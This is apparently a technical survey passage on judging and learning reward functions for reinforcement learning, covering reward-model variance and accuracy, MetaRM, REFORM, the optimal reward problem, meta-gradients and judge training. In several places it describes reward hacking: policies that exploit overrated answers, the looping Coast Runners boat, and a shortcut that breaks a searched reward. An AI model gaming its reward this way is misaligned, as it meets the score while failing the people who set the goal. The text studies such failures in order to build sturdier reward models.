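Model 2 uses nearly all of its range to separate D from the rest, but this policy never writes D. In the simplest form of policy training, the push on each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean. A step of the same size raises the share of A from 20% to 22.2% with model 1, but only to 20.06% with model 2. GRPO would largely make up for this, because it divides these reward differences by the standard deviation within each group of answers. But it would also magnify model 2's errors, and an error just over 0.01 is enough to put B above A.

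Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large, however accurate the reward model is.

The researchers tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's choices and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate but had a variance of 0.11. The other five had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes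 through the prompts, training with a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training with ArmoRM itself.

Across these reward signals, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but that is weak evidence because the researchers had deliberately included a model that was accurate and slow. High variance makes a policy change faster, but whether it changes in the right direction also depends on the reward model's accuracy. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

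Variance also depends on the policy. If a policy often wrote D, Model 2 in the table would train it quite well. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

### Does accuracy predict how the policy turns out?

Accuracy is a good guide to a reward model's usefulness in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their results on these tests.

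The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The weakest reward models produced weak policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that did about equally well, close to the 60.3 of a comparable policy trained with DPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had a different starting model from the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the top scorers on the benchmark barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise engineers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model. Gehrmann has a more basic doubt about general benchmarks. A common scale may not suit reward models because they encode their makers' own rules, for example on what to refuse.

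Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested the link with human voters. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, and used nine well-known reward models to train nine copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and DPO then trained its copy to prefer the top answer to a randomly chosen lower-ranked one. Over six days, users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

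The original model had an Arena score of 1178, and the nine trained copies scored between 1172 and 1216. Four of them scored below the original, but by less than the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with Arena scores. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

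The experiment tested only nine reward models, and its set-up favoured accuracy. DPO uses only the order of the answers, so the size of the gaps between their scores had no effect. All the answers came from the original model, so the reward models never scored answers from a policy that training had changed.

The creative-writing experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, released in October 2026, remove that second advantage. Their reference judge, Gold, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes for pairs of stories. It agrees with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The researchers used Gold's choices to train two types of smaller judge. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning and were trained with GRPO. "Answer-Only" judges, which just name the better story, were trained to imitate Gold's choices. The researchers then used each judge to train a policy through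 online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs for the judge to compare. Gold compared the resulting stories, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than Answer-Only judges at every size, but policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

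| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-Only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points. On the usual Elo scale, a policy with that lead wins about two comparisons in three.

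The partly trained judge that worked better than a later copy of itself is another case of this mismatch. Over 300 steps of training, the 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge's agreement with Gold rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, but the copy from step 250, with 79.2% agreement, was the better trainer.

These ratings depend heavily on Gold, which is an Answer-Only judge from the same model family and may have the same preferences as the judges that did well. When a different, larger model from that family compared 80 pairs of stories from the two types of policy, it chose the Answer-Only side 42 times, no better than chance. In one setting, 94% of the Answer-Only stories opened with the same line. The experiments show that accuracy on a fixed set of stories isn't enough to tell which judge trains better by Gold's ratings, but they don't show that readers would prefer the winning stories.

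### Why a fixed reward model gets worse

OpenAI's summarisation project showed that a reward model tends to lose accuracy on answers unlike those it learned from. Some of that loss can exist before the policy has changed. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, one reward model trained only on a standard dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was about to train.

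Training then makes this worse, because it pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model scores 99 out of 100 answers correctly and scores the other one far too high. It would be 99% accurate on randomly chosen answers, but a policy trained to maximize its score would learn to write the overrated answer every time.

The Elo ratings in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* show the decline during training. With a trained 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, one policy's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of the same judge, a policy was at 542 by then. Policies fell an average of 130 points from their peaks with Thinking judges and 60 with Answer-Only ones. Larger policies also peaked sooner under a Thinking judge of fixed size. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion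 one at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end. This may be because more capable policies find the judge's weaknesses faster, but the ratings alone can't confirm it.

The spread of scores shrinks too. In *MetaRM*, Dou and colleagues had the policy write two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the differences in reward clustered more tightly as training went on. Some of this narrowing may be correct, since a policy in training often writes more uniform answers, which deserve more similar scores. Whatever the cause, the policy has less to learn from when the scores are closer together.

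Developers can collect new human comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them, but this takes time and money in every round. Dou and colleagues looked for a way to update the reward model using only the old comparisons and unlabelled new answers.

### MetaRM: restoring the spread

Let $\theta$ now stand for the reward model's parameters. Each training step of MetaRM has four parts:

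1. The method takes $k$ answers $s_1,\dots,s_k$ that the current policy has written to one prompt, and computes the "difference loss",

$$J_\theta = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(\lvert r_\theta(x,s_i)-r_\theta(x,s_j)\rvert\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

2. It moves the parameters a small step in the direction that increases $J$, giving $\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J_\theta$. This is gradient ascent, and $\eta$ is the size of the step.
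3. At the shifted parameters $\theta'$, it computes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss $L$ on the old human comparisons, and the gradient of that loss.
4. It goes back to the original parameters and applies that gradient there: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\theta'}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

A higher difference loss is better, despite the name. For two answers, it is 0.25 if their scores are equal and 0.44 if their scores differ by 2. It meets both conditions for a meta-reward because it scores the reward model and training uses it to change the reward model. Later methods train rubrics for a similar ability to tell answers apart.

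The detour through $\theta'$ needs some explanation. Simply raising $J$ would teach the reward model to exaggerate every difference, whether real or not. MetaRM makes the exaggeration temporary, and keeps only the correction that the human comparisons call for once it is in place. For a small $\eta$, Dou and colleagues show that this is approximately the same as minimising

$$L_\theta + \eta\,\nabla L_\theta\cdot\nabla J_\theta.$$

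The second term is lowest when a step that reduces the preference loss also widens the gaps between the new answers. Training therefore favours learning from the old comparisons in ways that also help to separate the new answers.

Dou and colleagues tried this in 2024 on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is small and weak by today's standards. In each round they updated the reward model and then used it to train the policy with PPO. People compared the trained policy's answers to 100 prompts with the model's answers from before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy; the other comparisons were ties or losses.

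| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

The best round of MetaRM also beat ordinary PPO, by 58% to 18% on harmless dialogue, 67% to 5% on helpful dialogue and 54% to 27% on summaries. Choosing the best round makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons stayed about the same as with ordinary training, so the reward model could still rank the old kind of answers despite the extra spread.

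The win rate fell in the last round of every task. On dialogue, the reward was still rising in the fourth round, so only outside evaluation could reveal the decline. The weakness is in $J$, which rises when two new answers get different scores, even if the worse answer gets the higher score. Only the old comparisons connect score differences to quality, and they become less relevant as the policy moves further from them.

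### REFORM: training on the reward model's own errors

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for answers that a reward model scores incorrectly. Their method, REFORM, needs answers whose quality is known without asking a person, and it gets them by controlling who writes them.

A policy trained on human preferences writes the good answers. At each step, it proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method picks one that keeps the reward low and the text fluent. The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. For bad answers, Pathmanathan and Huang train a second policy on the same preferences with the labels swapped, and steer it towards high rewards. They do this only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work found to have an outsized influence on what a reward model learns. A new good answer counts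 as a failure if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a new bad answer counts as one if it scores above the original preferred answer. The method adds each failure to the training data with the order corrected, and trains a new reward model from scratch.

The test for a failure is a meta-reward for one point of the reward function. Unlike MetaRM's difference loss, it depends on which answer is better. Searching for bad answers with high scores is reward hacking on a small scale, so it tests the reward model on the kinds of answers a policy would move toward during training.

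On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, REFORM enlarged the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. A rival method that recombines existing answers used 340,296. Pathmanathan and Huang then padded the test answers with extra words, repeated or capitalised harmful phrases, and misspelled harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of REFORM's reward models less than that of ordinary ones or the rival's, though capitalisation was a partial exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine more mistakes and could be due to chance. An AI judge rated policies trained on the repaired reward models as harmless as before or slightly more so.

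REFORM steers the preference-trained policy towards answers that the reward model scores low, and relies on those answers still being good. If the policy writes a bad one, the low score was right, and training on the "correction" adds an error to the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check how often the answers were as good or as bad as intended, but they trained on the answers without human review, which they suggest adding. They also note that no search of this kind can find every failure. A policy trained on the repaired model can still move towards errors that the search missed, and finding those may require training the policy and examining what it does.

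## Scoring a reward function by the agent it trains

The most direct test of a reward function is to train an agent on it and measure how well the agent does at the real task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took this idea from evolution. Evolutionary success means leaving descendants, but animals are born with drives such as hunger, thirst and curiosity rather than a drive to maximize their number of descendants. These drives persist because animals that learned from them left more descendants. An engineer can do the same by using the real goal only to score agents, and searching for the reward function that trains the highest-scoring one.

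### The optimal reward problem

In symbols, the search looks for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} F(L(r)).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. $L$ is the learning process, which takes a candidate $r$, trains a fresh agent on it and returns the outcome. The outcome may be the trained agent or, as in the original work, a record of everything the agent did in its lifetime. The fitness function $F$ turns that outcome into a number. "Arg max" picks the candidate with the highest number, which is the optimal reward $r^*$. The agent learns only from $r$.

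Luck plays a part in any single lifetime, so Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward by an average:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

$M$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, $A(r)$ is an agent that learns from $r$, and $h$ is the history that the agent produces in $M$.

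$F(L(r))$ meets both conditions for a meta-reward, since it scores a reward function and the search uses it to choose one. The search is also a bilevel optimisation, in which an inner loop trains a policy on the current reward and an outer loop changes the reward based on the policy's fitness.

One candidate in $\mathcal{R}$ gives the agent a reward equal to the fitness it gains at each step. The optimal reward can't have a lower average fitness than this one, because both are in $\mathcal{R}$. The experiments tested whether some other reward does better.

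### The original experiments

Singh, Lewis and Barto used a simulated six-by-six grid, with walls dividing it into four rooms. In the first experiment, one corner has food and another has water, and these corners change from one lifetime to the next. The agent gains one point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. After it drinks, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step.

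The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed value to every combination of hunger and thirst. Lifetimes lasted 75,000 steps. These were the values of the best reward function:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of the time, but they made water so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

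The second experiment put food in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 to a hungry agent with a half-open box and −0.05 to a hungry agent otherwise. That small difference made the agent practise opening boxes, so it could feed efficiently as soon as food appeared. An agent trained on the best fitness-based reward only started learning to open boxes and eat at step 10,000.

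Singh and colleagues also report that the fitness-based agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which took ten steps on average. The other agent ran back and forth between the boxes, which was quicker. Its behaviour before the food arrived looks like play, and the search had found a reward for this behaviour without anyone defining play or curiosity.

### Why the best training reward can differ from the goal

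An agent with unlimited foresight, a perfect model of its world and plenty of time would need only the true reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a different reward helps real agents because they have limits, and that the right reward depends on those limits.

Suppose an agent that looks only one step ahead is between two cells. One is worth 1 and ends the episode. The other is empty, and the cell beyond it is worth 10.

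| Reward used for training | Value of the cell worth 1 | Value of the empty cell | What the agent does | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | Takes the 1 | 1 |
| True reward, plus 2 for entering the empty cell | 1 | 2 | Enters the empty cell, then takes the 10 | 10 |

Fitness counts only the true reward, so the second agent scores 10, not 12. Any bonus above 1 would have the same effect. An agent that looked two steps ahead would compare 1 with 10 and wouldn't need a bonus. But if the bonus were 12 and the agent could earn it again by staying in the empty cell, the agent would stay there forever, much like the boat in Coast Runners.

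Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead a simulated bird could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. The bird lives in three dead-end corridors, and a worm appears at the end of one of them. For each planning depth, the researchers searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently from the same place. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At a depth of 8, it could always see a route to the worm, and no other reward improved on the true reward. At depths in between, the reward they found helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

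Other limits have similar effects. In a variant of this world, the bird can't see the worm until it reaches it. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the world ignores where it has already looked, so it predicts worms in places where it found them before. Singh and colleagues report that over 10,000 steps, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms when it learned from the fitness-based reward, 60.5 when it moved at random, and 408.7 when it learned from the best reward they found. That reward gave a weight of 0.989 to actions not taken recently and 0.147 to eating.

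Reward shaping couldn't have achieved this, because it leaves the best plan unchanged in any model of the world, and this bird was already following the best plan in a wrong model.

So $r^*$ depends on the learner as well as the goal. A bonus that helps a short-sighted agent may be useless or harmful to a better one. Some rewards do carry over, though. Sorg and colleagues found a reward that led an agent to avoid places where its model predicted badly. In a second world with a different source of modelling errors, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step with that reward, compared with 0.081 with a reward searched for in that world and 0.034 with the true reward.

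### Searching by trial

The simplest search trains an agent on every candidate reward function, but the number of candidates grows quickly as the function gains adjustable parts. One grid search in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments, with 300 simulated lifetimes per function. The total of almost 94 million lifetimes per environment is practical only because the agents and environments are tiny.

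Evolutionary methods try fewer candidates. CMA-ES, a common one, draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, scores them, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the high scorers. It needs only the scores, so it works even when nobody knows why a candidate did well.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies on that property. It considers a developer who can record everything in a few training environments but receives only a total score from a larger set of validation environments. For example, a client might let a developer test a security tool on a private network without sharing the logs. PPO trains policies on the training environments with an altered reward, and CMA-ES adjusts that reward to raise the policies' score under the original reward on the validation environments.

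In simulated control tasks, the resulting policies did better in new environments than policies trained with ordinary PPO. They did about as well as policies from domain randomisation, which trains directly on a wide range of environments and would need full recordings from all of them. The optimal reward is used here to address a limit in the training data, whereas Sorg and colleagues used it to address limits in the agent.

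Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran a carefully controlled search for reward functions and published its tests and rules beforehand. The agents move through small rooms with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward gives the agent four "needs": to see a new view, pick something up, put something down, and open or close something. Meeting a need earns reward, and twelve numbers set how much each need matters, how far one event satisfies it and how fast it returns.

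CMA-ES and random search each tried 120 candidates on two tasks. Metoyer retested the three best from each method and kept one winner per method. The final comparison included a third task that the search had never used. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, with 20 training runs per entry.

| Reward added to the task's own | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
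|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Winner of random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Winner of CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Earlier hand-designed reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both searched rewards helped on all three tasks. On the new task, however, the hand-designed reward did best. Agents trained on it solved the task in 20 of 20 runs, compared with 4 for the best reward CMA-ES found. Both kinds of reward encourage exploration, pickups and door openings, but in that task the hand-designed one counts only picking up keys and opening the locked door. Its designer had built in which events matter, while the search could only use pickups and door openings in general.

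### Differentiating through learning

A search by trial and error gets one number from each training run, the trained policy's fitness. If the reward function has adjustable parameters $\phi$ and the learning algorithm is a series of smooth updates, calculus can also show how a small change to each parameter would have changed that fitness. Researchers call this derivative a meta-gradient.

Consider one step of inner training. Let $J_\phi(\theta)$ be the average training reward that a policy with parameters $\theta$ earns. A step of size $\alpha$ gives

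$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\phi(\theta).$$

The fitness of the new policy is $F(\theta')$. The reward parameters don't appear in $F$ directly and affect it only through $\theta'$. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\phi} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla F(\theta') = \alpha\,\big(\nabla_\phi \nabla_\theta J_\phi(\theta)\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla F(\theta').$$

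The last factor, $\nabla F(\theta')$, is the direction in which the policy should move to increase fitness. The mixed derivative before it measures how changing the reward would alter the direction of the policy's step. The product is positive for a reward parameter if raising that parameter would have pushed the policy towards higher fitness.

The short-sighted agent makes a small worked case. Let it enter the empty cell with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and start at $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. Its average fitness is $10p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 9p$, or 5.5. Let $\phi$ be the bonus for entering the empty cell. The agent counts only the next reward, so

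$$J_\phi(\theta) = \phi p + (1-p), \qquad \frac{dJ_\phi}{d\theta} = (\phi - 1)\,p(1-p) = 0.25(\phi-1).$$

1. With no bonus ($\phi = 0$) and a step size of 1, training moves $\theta$ to −0.25. The probability $p$ falls to 0.438 and fitness falls to 4.94, so training on the true reward has made the agent worse.
2. The meta-gradient is $9p'(1-p') \times 0.25$, where $p'$ is the new probability of 0.438. This comes to 0.55, and since it is positive, the bonus should go up.
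3. An outer step of size 4 raises the bonus to 2.2. Training again from $\theta = 0$ now moves $\theta$ to 0.30, $p$ rises to 0.575 and fitness rises to 6.2.

The outer loop has found a useful bonus from a single inner step, without trying a range of values. Barto (2010) describes an early version of the method, which starts with a random reward function and improves it by following the gradient in the hunger-and-thirst and boxes worlds. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extends the approach to neural-network policies for Atari games and simulated robots.

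Real training has thousands of inner steps, each depending on those before it. Tracing the reward's effect back through all of them takes too much memory and computation, so most methods trace only the last few steps, which can miss effects that take longer to appear.

In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) avoid the chain by assuming that inner training has settled at a stable end point. They then use implicit gradients to calculate how that end point would shift if the reward changed. Their reward can combine a learned term with weighted copies of the true reward and a designer's hints. If the hints lead to bad policies, the outer loop can set their weight to zero. Ignoring the hints altogether can produce an equally good fitness score, so the outer objective also favours rewards that let an agent learn without looking far ahead.

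### What a learned reward can capture

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues used meta-gradients to learn much richer reward functions than the tables of values in the first experiments. Their reward function is a neural network that takes the agent's whole history as input, including the true rewards it has received. Each lifetime starts with a new task and an untrained policy, so the reward function is the only thing that passes from one lifetime to the next. The fitness is the true reward over the whole lifetime, which can span thousands of attempts at a task.

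The method traces the reward's effect through five policy updates. A second network estimates the true reward the agent will earn over the rest of its lifetime. With this estimate, the method can credit the reward function for exploration that lowers true reward at first but raises it much later.

The researchers tested the method in four small grid worlds:

- In a set of empty rooms with a hidden goal, the learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going straight back to it. A standard novelty bonus kept pulling the agent away to explore.
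- In a room with three objects of unknown value, the reward led the agent to try the two that might be good and avoid the one that was always bad. It then favoured the better of the two for the rest of the lifetime.
- In a room where the agent needed a key to open boxes, the learned reward led to near-optimal exploration. Agents that trained on the true reward never learned to open a box.
- When two objects swapped values every 250 attempts, the reward began to penalise the current favourite a few attempts before the swap, which made the agent quicker to change.

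Results were much worse when the network saw only the current step instead of the history. In three of the four worlds, they were also worse when the fitness covered single attempts instead of the whole lifetime.

A learned reward was easier to reuse than a learned policy. It still worked for agents with reversed controls, extra diagonal moves, or a different learning algorithm, whereas policies learned across many tasks did poorly with reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what to achieve, while a policy captures how to do it with particular controls. When the controls stayed the same, though, RL², which passes on a policy, did better than the learned reward, which leaves the agent to learn everything else from scratch.

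### FunPRM: correcting rewards by the model they train

The same calculation can correct the data that trains a reward model. In *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the inner loop trains a process reward model rather than a policy. This model scores the steps of a solution as well as the finished answer. The solutions are computer programs, and each function counts as a step.

Unit tests show reliably whether a finished program works, but they can't score half a program. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a language model complete each partial program several times, and use the share of successful completions as the step's score. These scores are noisy, so the method adds an adjustable correction to each one and keeps the result between 0 and 1. It then repeats three operations:

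1. It trains the reward model for one step on the corrected scores of partial programs.
2. It measures the updated model's error on finished programs, for which the test results are known.
3. It adjusts the corrections in the direction that would have made this error smaller.

The meta-gradient has a simple form if the training loss is the squared error. Let $f_\phi(s)$ be the model's score for a partial program $s$, and $g$ the corrected score it should learn. One training step gives

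$$\phi' = \phi - 2\alpha\,\big(f_\phi(s) - g\big)\,\nabla f_\phi(s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial \phi'}{\partial g} = 2\alpha\,\nabla f_\phi(s).$$

If $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the error on finished programs, then

$$\frac{dE_{\text{clean}}}{dg} = 2\alpha\,\nabla f_\phi(s)\cdot\nabla E_{\text{clean}}(\phi').$$

If training the model to score this partial program higher would increase its error on finished programs, the derivative is positive and the method lowers $g$. Zhang and colleagues estimate the derivative by shifting the model's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and comparing the results.

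The main test used 131 recent programming problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight programs for each, and the reward model picked one. With the full method, 80.9% of the chosen programs were correct, compared with 77.1% for o4-mini alone. Without the correction, 80.2% were correct. The correction therefore made a difference of only one problem, 106 against 105, which is almost no evidence that it helps. FunPRM also beat rival methods overall with four other language models. Those comparisons don't isolate the correction either, because FunPRM also divides programs into functions and trains on different data.

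### Language models that write reward code

A reward function can also be a short program, and language models are good at writing those. The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which NVIDIA released in 2023. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes how it works. GPT-4 reads the source code of a simulated environment and writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each, scores the policies with a fitness function and keeps the most promising candidate. GPT-4 then uses a written summary of how each part of that reward changed during training to write the next batch. On most tasks, Eureka's rewards did better than those written by human experts.

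Eureka still searches by trial, but its candidates aren't random, because the language model can use information from its training about skills such as walking or balancing. Engineers can also read the winning reward function. However, Eureka depends on people to supply the fitness function.

Cardenoso and Caarls remove that requirement in their system, LEARN-Opt, which receives only a plain-language description of the machine and the goal. Language models write both the candidate rewards and the measures the system uses to rank the trained policies. The results were as good as Eureka's or better, and cheap language models found rewards comparable to those from larger ones. But the average candidate failed, and the system needed several complete runs to find a good one.

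Having a language model write both the reward and the fitness measure also creates a new risk. Suppose the goal is for a robot to run, and the model interprets that as forward speed. It may then base both the reward and the fitness measure on forward speed, and a robot that throws itself forward and falls would score well on both. The fitness score can reveal when a reward fails to produce the behaviour as the model interpreted it, but not when the reward and the measure share a misinterpretation.

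### Training runs, noise and the choice of fitness

Each score requires training an agent, which is the most obvious drawback of this method. Metoyer's search took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each to choose among 240 candidates with twelve parameters. Meta-gradients avoid separate runs for each candidate, but Zheng and colleagues still made 200,000 updates to the reward, each based on 64 simulated lifetimes running in parallel. Measures such as EPIC evaluate reward functions without training a policy.

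Usaratniwart and colleagues save time by starting each new training run from the best policy of the previous round. A reward function's score then depends partly on what that policy learned from earlier rewards. A reward that works well as the last stage of training might not train a good policy from scratch.

Learning is also noisy, so two runs with the same reward can end differently. In Metoyer's search, each candidate's score came from six runs, three on each task. The three CMA-ES finalists averaged 0.69 in the search but only 0.56 when Metoyer retested them with 20 new runs each. The three finalists from random search rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and overtook them. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select lucky ones, so a drop on retesting is expected. That doesn't explain why the random-search finalists rose, and Metoyer suggests that the new set of random starting conditions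 may have contributed. Retesting finalists on new runs is a precaution that takes little compute compared with the search itself.

The hardest requirement is that the fitness function be right and that it be measured in environments containing the problems that matter. If the designers of Coast Runners had used the game's score as fitness, the optimal reward would have been the one that best taught the boat to go in circles. Gupta and colleagues' method can discard a designer's misleading hints, but it also assumes that the true reward is correct.

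Metoyer tested what happens when the environment changes after the search. He gave agents a new action that instantly satisfied all four needs, and retrained them in the DoorKey task with the best reward function CMA-ES had found. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with no added reward. Under this reward function, three of the four needs never return within an episode, so once the agent has used the new action, picking up the key and opening the door earn it nothing extra.

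The agents mostly failed to learn the task rather than becoming fixated on the shortcut. Late in training they used the shortcut on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing among its seven actions at random. The search couldn't select for a reward that would withstand the shortcut, because none of the environments used to measure fitness contained it. Metoyer recommends including such exploits in the search, but this works only for exploits that someone has already thought of.

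In these small worlds, a program can compute fitness by counting meals or opened doors. No such count exists for the quality of an essay or medical advice, so the Chatbot Arena experiment had to use people's votes.

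## Scoring judgements against human labels, critiques and outcomes

A cheaper approach than training a policy on each reward function is to score single judgements, by comparing each one with something from outside the reward model. The simplest comparison uses only the verdict. If a judgement $j$ ends with the verdict $\hat{l}$ and the reference label is $l$, its meta-reward is

$$m(j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

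GRPO can train a generative reward model, or judge, on this score just as it trains a policy, using a group of judgements of the same pair instead of a group of answers. Every token in a judgement gets the same advantage, so training also changes the reasoning, even though the score depends only on the verdict.

### Training judges to match labels

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) train judges this way without collecting human comparisons. They need pairs in which the better answer is known, so they produce a worse answer on purpose. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model alters the prompt and answers the altered version, which usually gives a fluent answer to the wrong question. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer is one that reaches the wrong result. The only human input is the prompts and the known results of the mathematics problems.

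Judges often favour an answer because of its position. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, an untrained model with 8 billion parameters changed its verdict on 44% of pairs. A stricter version of the reward therefore gives a score of 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that guesses at random gets this score a quarter of the time instead of half, and one that always picks the first answer never gets it. Training on the ordinary reward raised the share of pairs the model judged correctly in both orders from 30.2% to 39.1%, and the stricter reward raised it to 43.9%. The stricter reward only removes guesses based on position, though, and not shortcuts such as always picking the longer answer, which gives the same verdict in either order.

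*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Under the standard GRPO formula, this has the same effect as using 1 and 0, because the formula standardises rewards within each group. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts, their judge's score rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on one test and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on another. If they used the standard formula, these differences are probably noise, which is a reason for caution about small gains in this kind of work.

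RM-R1 also has a stage before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sees the reference label for a pair and writes out reasoning that justifies it, and the judge learns to imitate about 8,700 of these examples. It also follows instructions to sort each task into one of two types. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric before comparing the answers, and for a reasoning task, it first solves the problem itself. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose in stages:

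| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| Label matching alone | 89.5% |
| Label matching, with the instructions | 90.8% |
| Imitation, then label matching, with the instructions | 91.4% |

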